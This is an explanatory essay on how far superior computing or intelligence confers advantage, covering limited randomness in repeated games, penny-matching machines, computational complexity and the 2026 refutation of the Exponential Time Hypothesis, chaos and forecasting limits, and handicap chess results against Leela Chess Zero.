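Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, treat random bits as a resource that a player can run short of. A player needs n random bits, one per round, to play n rounds safely. If the player has only n(1 − γ) bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can gain an average of at least γ per round. With 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, γ is 0.1, and the opponent can expect to win at least 550 rounds and lose at most 450.

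To do this, the opponent lists all 2^900 ways the tosses could have fallen, works out what the player would do in each case, and bets on the majority. If the possibilities are evenly divided, the opponent has an even chance of winning the round, but it eliminates half of them. If they nearly all agree, it learns little but almost certainly wins. Either way, the player loses money or reveals information about its tosses. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game that requires randomness, showing that the number of random bits a player needs always grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

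No real computer could list 2^900 (about 10^271) possibilities, so a player with too few coins may still be safe in practice. It can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on these functions, but nobody has proved that any exist.

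Budinich and Fortnow show that if one-way functions exist, a player needs only a tiny fraction of the usual coin flips to be almost safe from an opponent with realistic limits on its computing time. If one-way functions don't exist, according to Hubáček and colleagues, an efficient opponent can gradually reconstruct the seed behind the player's moves and gain an advantage. They left open how large that advantage is.

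A player can also make up for a shortage of coin tosses by computing for longer than its opponent, using the extra computation to hide its own moves. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under certain assumptions about which problems are hard, such a player can manage with a number of tosses proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the length of the game adds only a fixed number of tosses.

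Encryption can also turn a shortage of information into a shortage of computing power. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) considers a version of matching pennies in which the evader seals its choice in an envelope before the matcher moves. The matcher cannot see inside, so computing power gives neither player an advantage. The players can replace the envelope with an encrypted message that commits the evader to its choice and hides that choice from anyone with ordinary computing power. A matcher with unlimited power could decode the message and win every time.

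### People against penny-matching machines

People could protect themselves in matching pennies by tossing real coins. When they try to be random in their heads, they fall into habits that even a very small machine can exploit.

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built such a machine out of relays (electrically operated switches). In his paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger suggested that a machine able to adjust to its surroundings might be useful to the telephone industry. Shannon described his machine in a 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023).

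*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains the two designs. Shannon's machine sorts recent play into eight situations, according to whether the person won the round before last, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won the last round. For each situation, the machine records whether the person repeated or changed the last two times it arose. If they did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that they will do it again and plays accordingly. Otherwise it chooses at random.

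The machine stored two bits for each of eight situations, 16 bits in all, and "beat all comers", according to a book review in the South China Morning Post. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) mentions one exception, Shannon. Breazu and colleagues wrote their own program, which also usually beat people, but they don't give the scores because they had too few games for reliable statistics. Another program, which models how people try to outguess each other, beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

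The machine wins because people find it hard to make choices without a pattern. Anyone who chose by tossing a coin could break even against it on average. Lack of memory can't explain these losses, since a human brain can store more than 16 bits.

The machines also have patterns. At Bell Labs, Shannon's machine played Hagelbarger's several thousand times and won by about 55 to 45, although Hagelbarger's used about twice as many relays. Hagelbarger attributed this to the smaller machine's agility. That makes sense, since Shannon's machine stores only the last two occasions, while the counters in Hagelbarger's can take longer to reverse. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 200 rounds each, and Shannon's design won all ten, by an average of about 113 to 87, although Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of them after 50 rounds.

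More memory helps if the program uses it well. The program by Breazu and colleagues searches its opponent's whole history for earlier occurrences of the latest sequence of plays, looking for longer and longer matches. It beat Shannon's design in all ten 200-round matches, by about 114 to 86 on average, although it was behind in three of them after 50 rounds.

### When being weaker helps

In a zero-sum game, extra computing power never hurts the player who has it. In other games it can, because a player known to be incapable of doing something can sometimes force its opponent to do it instead.

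*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies repeated games between a finite automaton and an opponent with no computational limits. In a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold any automaton down to the payoff the automaton could guarantee if it had to reveal its moves in advance. In matching pennies, the automaton eventually loses every round. In some other games, however, the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one. The unlimited player has a strategy that does best against every automaton, so the weaker player can count on the stronger one to adapt, and can choose an automaton to which the best response is to give way.

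Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, gives an example in which players A and B both receive a large number to factor into primes. If only one of them factors it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both factor it, each gets 1, and if neither does, each loses 10. Suppose A's computer can't factor the number but B has a quantum computer that can. B knows that A will never factor it, so B does and gets 1, while A gets 3.

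If someone now offers A a free quantum computer, B no longer has to do the work, because A could do it too. The game then has three equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A still gets 3 in one of them but gets only 1 on average in the others. If A fears ending up in one of those, it should refuse the computer.

Seeman gives another example in which an improvement hurts a player in every equilibrium. The player initially gets 3. A subsidy for a move it used to avoid then makes that move its best choice whatever the opponent does. The opponent exploits this, and the player ends up with 0, even with the subsidy.

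A player's weakness helps in these games because it makes a threat believable. A threatens to leave the number unfactored, in which case both players would lose 10. Seeman compares this to a driver in a game of chicken removing the steering wheel. The threat requires an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and a zero-sum game has none because one side gains whatever the other loses.

A player in a zero-sum game can't benefit from having less computing power, and the proof is short. With perfect play, the player's payoff is the most it can guarantee against any opponent. More computing power adds strategies without removing any, so this guarantee can't fall. Seeman proves a related theorem, that in a two-player zero-sum game a player never ends up worse off if its own payoffs improve in every outcome, however its opponent's payoffs change.

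Because wars and business disputes are rarely zero-sum, this advantage could matter in practice. But the opponent has to know about the weakness, which, as Seeman points out, gives capable players a reason to pretend to be less capable. A stronger player could also get the same advantage by convincingly limiting its own options, for example by giving a decision to a simple machine that can't deviate from its instructions.

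### When faster computing wins

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009), each step of computation shrinks a player's payoff by a small fraction. The fraction is smaller for a player that has a faster computer or is more patient. A player may therefore know how to win but find that winning isn't worth the computing time.

In the Largest Integer game, two players each name a whole number. Whoever names the larger one gets 100, and they get 50 each if the numbers are equal. If the time players take doesn't reduce their payoffs, the game has no equilibrium, because either player could always do better by naming a larger number. When time does count against them, two evenly matched players keep adding digits until they have used up nearly everything they could win.

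The result changes if one player is much faster. Suppose each player's payoff halves every second, and writing one digit takes one step. One computer performs a million steps per second and the other a trillion, the speeds Fortnow and Santhanam use to illustrate their model. The faster player can write a number with 100 million digits in a ten-thousandth of a second and keep almost all of its payoff. The slower player would need 100 seconds to match it, by which time its payoff would have halved 100 times. Fortnow and Santhanam remark in closing that the more patient or more powerful player should win this game, but they don't give a full proof.

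They prove much more about a game in which the faster computer may lose. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he can factor it. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, because he can try every possible factor. Once computing time reduces a player's payoff, the result depends on how hard factoring is. If some efficient method nearly always works, Bob wins. If factoring is hard for typical numbers of the kind Alice can quickly produce, there is an equilibrium in which she sends a number about as long as she can write before the time outweighs the gain from winning, and Bob gives up immediately.

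Alice can win even if Bob's computer is much faster than hers, because she moves first and can choose a problem, such as factoring, that is much easier to set than to solve. If she can run a thousand steps, Bob may be able to run a million, a billion, or any other fixed power of her number. As computers improve and both players can run more steps, the difficulty of factoring grows faster than Bob's advantage.

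## Limits on what thinking can solve or predict

Alice can beat Bob's faster computer because factoring gets harder more quickly than computers improve. Some writers argue that most important problems are like this, so even a huge increase in computational power would let us solve only slightly larger ones. Others argue that in chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow so fast that even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict far ahead. The mathematics behind both arguments is largely sound, but people disagree about how many real contests depend on solving such problems exactly or forecasting chaotic systems far in advance.

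### Problems that double in difficulty

Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through a list of towns, and each extra town doubles the work. If its computer can handle 40 towns in a day, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about 50, because 2^10 is 1,024. A computer a million times as fast can handle about 60. If the work grew with the square of the number of towns instead, the computer a thousand times as fast could handle about 1,265.

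Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems with efficient algorithms, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Given 300 Facebook users, a program can check that they are all friends with each other by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, because three billion users form about 10^2,229 groups of 300 and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. An efficient algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including the delivery company's, would give efficient algorithms for all of them. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, which they write as P ≠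 NP.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam points out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't simulate molecules exactly if they have more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind likewise grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain would be 19%, and so on, levelling off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

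Naam's two examples differ greatly, though. With a trillion times more computing, the problem can be a million times larger if its difficulty grows with the square of its size, but only 40 units larger if its difficulty doubles with each unit. Naam also assumes that each new AI has the same amount of computing as the last. And if the first AI is twice as intelligent as its designers, the final one is four times as intelligent, which could still matter a great deal to them.

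Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that people who work on the hardest problems in mathematics need not worry about running out of work, because some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

### Why hard problems may not matter much

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes both writers and tries to state their argument fully, but thinks almost every step of it is doubtful or false. In Gwern's version, most important tasks belong to hard classes such as NP, and nobody can solve large examples of them. The best thinker would therefore handle only slightly larger examples than its rivals, gain only slightly more by doing so, and benefit little in the long run.

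One objection is that the theorems concern the worst cases, while most practical cases are much easier. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, which they could not have done if every extra city doubled the work. One planning program took 14.5 seconds to solve a satellite scheduling problem with nearly 20 million true-or-false variables, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form.

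People also rarely need a perfect answer. Researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, so a delivery company would lose almost nothing by using it.

It may also be possible to make the problem easier. Warehouse robots don't have to see as well as people if their owners paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor. This requires control of the warehouse, which an intruder wouldn't have.

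Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. A problem's difficulty may grow at the same rate for two computers even though one is a million times faster. This objection is weak for the delivery company's worst cases, where a millionfold advantage only raises the number of towns it can handle from 40 to 60, but it is much stronger when difficulty grows with the square or cube of the problem's size.

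In many contests, being able to solve slightly more can bring a large advantage. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may have a large advantage if the whole industry earns only a few percent. In a January 2018 blog post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in roughly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, and took this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns. But every 100 Elo points multiply the ratio of the two players' expected scores by about 1.8. Each 100-point gain takes far more computing than the last, but after eight of them, a program's expected score against its former self is 99%.

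Mathematics has turned out much worse for Myhrvold's argument than it looked when Gwern replied to it. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI released AI-written manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems. Finding a reasonably short proof is an NP problem, so an efficient algorithm for NP would find such proofs automatically, but the AI solved these problems without one. It failed on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so plenty of hard mathematics remains, but it isn't obvious why people would be better at that part.

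In a contest, both sides face the same hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, remarks that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity and wouldn't have to solve every NP problem.

### When an opponent chooses the problem

The reply about typical cases is weaker if an opponent can choose the cases. Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists, is usually very fast, but on a badly arranged list its running time grows with the square of the list's length. For a million items, this can take tens of thousands of times more work than usual. Gwern notes that an attacker who controls the list can exploit this to overload a computer.

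Encryption also lets the defender choose the problem the attacker must solve. Its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case. An approximate answer doesn't help the attacker, because an almost correct key won't decode the message.

For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose no more than three streets meet at any junction in a city, and the city wants to place cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has one at an end. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, describes this problem in a November 2026 post on Computational Complexity about a new textbook on hard problems. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a plan within less than 0.7% of the minimum for every such city. The much better result for the world tour doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a single map that nobody designed to be difficult. One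 of the October proofs settled the unique games conjecture, which establishes limits on approximation for many other problems.

An attacker can still get past encryption without factoring large numbers. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped fibre-optic cables, and obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. But these methods require agents, equipment and legal authority. A clever attacker that lacked these resources would have to acquire them first or find a software flaw it could exploit remotely.

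### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Until October 2026, theorists had a more precise conjecture about how hard some of these problems are. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2^n combinations of true and false values to try.

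Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables, however clever, needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, ten more variables would double the work, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle at most about 100 more variables in the same time.

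AI proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2^(n log log n / √(log n)),

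leaving out constants and less important factors. The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. It shrinks very slowly. If we use logarithms to base 2 and set the missing constant to 1, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.84 for a trillion.

The real algorithm is even less practical than these figures suggest. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods people already use to solve 3-SAT in practice.

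The refutation doesn't help the delivery company either, because translating its problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best exact algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2^n steps in the worst case. The new running time also grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't settle P versus NP, which was still open on December 3, 2026. For the same reason, the one-way functions that protect players with too few coin tosses may still exist.

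Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP might have little practical effect. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while ordinary programs still solve most of the problems people care about. Apart from codebreaking, he sees few practical problems left that would need P = NP.

The main change is that we have less reason to trust limits that nobody has proved. Theorists had used the hypothesis for 27 years to argue that other problems were hard. Those arguments have now lost their support, though the problems may still be hard. In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) disproved two similar assumptions by giving faster algorithms for finding three numbers that add up to zero and for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. The first algorithm cuts the number of steps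 from about n² to n^1.9992, and the second from about n³ to n^2.9995. For a million items, that saves about 1% at most, ignoring constant factors. These discoveries have hardly changed the limits in practice, but they make it risky to assume that a much cleverer opponent could never change them.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

A chaotic system is one in which small differences grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

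T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, the horizon grows by about ten days. The next thousandfold improvement adds another ten, however precise the first measurement was.

Extra computing can reduce rounding and other errors in the calculation. Once those errors are smaller than the measurement error, more computing can't extend the forecast further, because the calculation needs digits that nobody has measured.

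In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, set L = 5 cm apart. If two possible paths reach a disk a tiny distance d apart, the disk's curvature makes them meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach the next disk. With these dimensions, an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold at every bounce.

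An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

The multiplication is right, but Heninger's appeal to quantum mechanics is less convincing. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know an object's position and velocity together, but the limit is extremely small for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it would allow an initial error of about 6 × 10^−18 metres, small enough to predict about 22 bounces. Vibrating atoms and uneven surfaces would make prediction fail much earlier. Still, knowing the starting position some 17 million times more precisely adds only about ten bounces, so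 Heninger's broader point holds.

Even under this ceiling, one player can predict much better than another. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets a player predict about three bounces, while one a thousand times more accurate allows seven. If two players bet on the ball's position after six bounces, the player with the better camera has a huge advantage. If they bet on the second bounce or the thirtieth, the better camera hardly helps. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict eight bounces better than people can, by designing better cameras or machining the table more precisely.

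### The weather

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that forecasts seem to fail beyond a fixed time, however small the initial error.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in 1969 why finer measurements can extend weather forecasts only so far. Errors in small eddies spread to larger ones, and small eddies change faster than large ones. So each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they gain less forecast time than they did from the previous halving. In the standard theory of turbulence, each gain is about 63% of the one before, so the total gain can never exceed about 2.7 times the first.

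Machine-learned weather models have made it easier to test whether computation or data limits forecasts. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days, compared with the traditional limit of about two weeks. This suggests that better starting data would help more than faster computers.

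But Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the adjustments, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The adjustments helped a different model much less, which suggests that they partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. Models of this kind may also underestimate chaos. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one such model, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Taken at face value, the model's behavior would imply that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* gives a similar warning about papers that claim to predict chaotic systems with machine learning.

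### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger argues that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet professional pinball players do well by avoiding the unpredictable parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back. One critic on the forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness.

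The same arithmetic shows why steering can be easier than forecasting. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and wanted to keep the error below 2 cm. Since the error grows about fivefold per bounce, measuring the ball's position to within 4 mm would be enough. A player who could nudge it only every third bounce would need to measure to within 0.16 mm, and only every twelfth bounce, to within the size of an atom. A reply on the same forum describes speed, accurate prediction and forceful intervention as substitutes. For example, fusion reactors control turbulent plasma with fairly simple systems that react very fast.

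A fast enough player can beat even an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors at random. A robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan watches the other player's hand with a high-speed camera and responds before the person can tell. It doesn't have to predict the choice, but it needs the camera, a fast hand and an opponent who agrees to play it.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's essay, notes that controlling a chaotic system requires some way of putting a signal into it. An observer behind a window can't steer the pinball, however intelligent they are. In a contest, the opponent may also be able to influence the system, and if it responds strongly to small nudges, it will do so for both sides.

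A small push is also useful only if the player knows roughly what it will do. A butterfly might in principle prevent a hurricane, but nobody could work out a month in advance which butterfly to release. Anyone trying to steer the weather has to keep measuring and correcting within the prediction horizon. Around 1950, John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control the weather where they couldn't predict it, but we still can't steer hurricanes. According to the forum reply, governments could instead reduce the damage by changing taxes and insurance so that fewer people build on the coast. This doesn't require forecasting any particular storm, but it takes decades.

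Some unstable systems can be kept stable without constant correction. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically if left alone but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. Someone still has to attach a motor to vibrate the support and keep the motor running.

The same essay objects that people can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have achieved a great deal by finding the parts of the world that are predictable. A superior intelligence would gain little only if people had already found nearly all of those parts. Nobody has shown that they have, and Heninger and Johnson themselves expect many tasks to have plenty of room for improvement. But the objection doesn't establish that the advantage would be large, because it doesn't show how much predictability remains to be found in a given war or market.

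### Predicting averages and choosing what to measure

A player may also know how often something happens without knowing when it will happen next. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records give a good estimate of the chance. An insurer can make money from such estimates because it sells thousands of policies, but they are much less useful to a general who needs one dry day.

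Learning the averages takes time. To estimate a probability near one half with a typical error of one percentage point, a player needs about 2,500 independent observations. Those observations are useful only if the averages stay the same. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the long-run pattern changes unpredictably, or depends on how the system started. A superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

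Better judgement about what to measure can help even when better calculation can't. A coin toss is random to someone who sees only the result, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to predict it while the coin is in the air. People have beaten roulette by timing the ball and the wheel. A forecaster with few instruments can get a longer forecast by putting them where errors grow fastest.

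The player still has to obtain the instruments, get them close enough and wait for the readings. An opponent can make all of this harder by hiding what matters or by delaying its decision until no one has time to respond.

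## Handicap chess: how large a material deficit skill can overcome

Chess avoids most of these problems because both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. Organisers can also set the difference in resources exactly by removing pieces, and repeat the game as often as they like. This makes handicap chess the closest thing we have to a controlled experiment on how far skill can make up for fewer resources. In 2023, an extra queen seemed to be easily enough for an amateur to beat Stockfish, the strongest engine in the world. Engines built for handicap play now overcome much larger deficits than Stockfish did, especially in fast games.

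### An amateur against Stockfish

At the time of the 2023 experiment, titotal had an estimated rating of about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Stockfish 14 was rated about 3549. With equal armies, the rating formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games.

titotal lost only one game in ten against Stockfish playing without its queen. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, each side won two games out of four. Removing only a rook made the games far harder for titotal, although a rook is worth 5 points by the usual count, only one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 of these games in a row before drawing one, and needed roughly 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2%. When Stockfish gave up only a knight, titotal lost every game.

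According to titotal, the extra rook in a rook-odds game starts in a corner and rarely does much until late in the game. In the opening, the human is in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and loses most of the lead before the rook comes into play. Until then, the rook is like Lanchester's swordsmen waiting behind the front line, who add little to the fight.

If Stockfish still plays at its 3549 rating without its queen, a 90% score against it means that an 1100 player with an extra queen performs at about 3900. But Stockfish's developers built it to play from roughly equal positions, so the experiment may have measured how badly it handles a handicap as well as how much a queen is worth.

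### Engines built to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that judges positions with a neural network. Around the end of 2023, its volunteers began running bots on Lichess, a free chess website, using versions of the engine that start each game with certain pieces missing. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman hosts these bots on home computers and reports many of their results. He writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they passed a million games on December 6, 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds.

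Chess players write time limits as minutes plus seconds, so 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game and two extra seconds for every move. Games at about this speed are called blitz.

Grandmasters used to come out ahead at knight odds. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the engine Komodo Dragon had the best earlier record, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches at 15+10. Leela did no better at first, losing 7–3 to the Czech grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 games, and that he shortened the time limit during the match from 5+3 to 3+2 and then 3+1 to give Leela a better chance.

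By that autumn, a retrained version had scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15+10. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the first game of a knight-odds match at 3+2, drew two and lost the other 13. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was a comparatively good result. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a single win.

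By the rating formula, Navara's 70% score corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points over the 2024 version of the bot, and the later opponents' 4% corresponds to a deficit of about 550 points against the 2025 version. Navara was about as strong as those opponents, so the bot seems to have gained very roughly 700 points in 14 months. Navara's preparation and differences in time limits may account for part of this gain. Extra hardware probably doesn't, since the bot ran on four graphics cards against Navara and on a home computer in the later games.

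Nakamura also played two matches at larger handicaps, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). At queen odds he drew a bullet match, in which each player usually has about a minute per game. At rook odds and 3+2 he lost 9½–4½, winning two games and drawing five, even though he had the first move in eight of the 14 games. He had expected the larger handicap to help more than it did.

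Against top-50 grandmasters, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 between February and December 2025, mostly at 3+2. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts the grandmasters' average rating at 2714, which gives the bot a performance rating of 2909. It also suggests new piece values for the starting position. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. With these values, a rook is closer to a knight than in the usual 5 to 3, as we would expect from titotal's explanation.

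In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games at 3+0 (three minutes per player, with no time added per move), so the organisers allowed 3+1, which adds one second per move. International masters and grandmasters, who hold the two highest titles, then played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and even he had a losing record on his first day. The next best result was Felix Xie's 25–32.

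By the usual piece values, the human in these games starts with 36 points of material to Leela's 30, a lead of 20%. In 2023, a player rated 1100 who started with an 18% lead scored 50% against Stockfish.

The project opened a similar challenge at two-knight odds on March 21, 2026. Leela Chess Zero rates two knights as a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. A few days earlier, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had won convincingly at two-knight odds in test games at 3+1, which he hadn't managed at queen for knight.

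### Results in slow games

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected on a computer chess forum that blitz results may mostly show that people blunder when they hurry, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that cheating is harder to detect in long games and that titled players rarely agree to play them for small prizes. He accepted that a bot's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games. He roughly estimates that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200-rated player at 30+10.

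The best evidence from slow chess comes from an event at the Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025. Nineteen strong players competed for prize money, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Most of them used real boards and entered their moves online. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gave it a performance rating of 2321. In the 17 games against players with a national or international title, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, for a performance rating of 2417.

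The Leela Chess Zero project then checked the games with Lichess's accuracy score, which uses Stockfish to estimate how much each move reduced the player's winning chances. No human won with a score below 97%, and some lost with 90–92%. These scores are weak evidence that winning with an extra rook requires nearly perfect play, because anyone who starts with a winning position and keeps it to the end can't have lost much of their winning chances and will therefore score high. The way Leela won is more informative. Its wins rarely came from obvious blunders and usually came from complicated tactics that masters can often find if they have enough time.

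At knight odds, Leela won both of its slow games in Jerusalem, including one against the highest-rated player there, an international master rated 2463. At two-knight odds, it won one game, lost one and drew three, one of them because of a computer crash.

Grandmaster Joel Benjamin did better in a knight-odds match in January 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the format as eight games at 60+30, with Leela moving almost instantly. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he could at worst tie the match. The developers made a major improvement to the bots' search a month later.

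### Break-even handicaps

The table gives the human rating at which each handicap produces an even score. Some figures are performance ratings and others are estimates by the people who run the bots.

| Handicap | Time limit | Human rating for an even score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90+30 | about 2600 | estimate by Leela Chess Zero; only two games in Jerusalem |
| Knight | 45+30 | about 2700 | the same estimate, adjusted for time |
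| Knight | 10+5 | about Nakamura's level | estimate by Kaufman |
| Knight | 3+2 | above Nakamura's level | Nakamura scored 12.5% in 16 games |
| Rook | 90+30 | 2320 to 2400 | 31 games; the higher figure is an estimate |
| Rook | 45+30 | about 2500 | estimate, adjusted for time |
| Rook | mostly 3+2 | about 2900 | 59 games against top-50 players |
| Two knights | 90+30 | 1740 to 2000 | five games; the higher figure is an estimate for adults |
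| Queen for knight | 3+1 | about 2600 | more than 400 games |
| Queen | blitz | nearly 2400 | estimate by Leela Chess Zero |
| Two bishops, against Stockfish | engine takes about a second per move | about 1100 | titotal's four games |

The last row differs from the others mainly because of the engine. Stockfish would easily beat everyone in the table at ordinary chess, but the Leela bots do better at a handicap because they choose moves differently.

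### How the bots take advantage of human mistakes

An ordinary engine looks for the move that gives the best result against the best possible reply. This works well from a level position. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, and the move it ranks highest may be one that makes it easy for the human to win.

Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, compares two losing moves in the same position. One gives up a rook, and the other allows a checkmate that begins with a sacrifice. Against perfect play, allowing the checkmate is worse because it loses faster. But even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, whereas giving up the rook is practically the same as resigning. Kaufman argues that the better move is the one with the better expected result.

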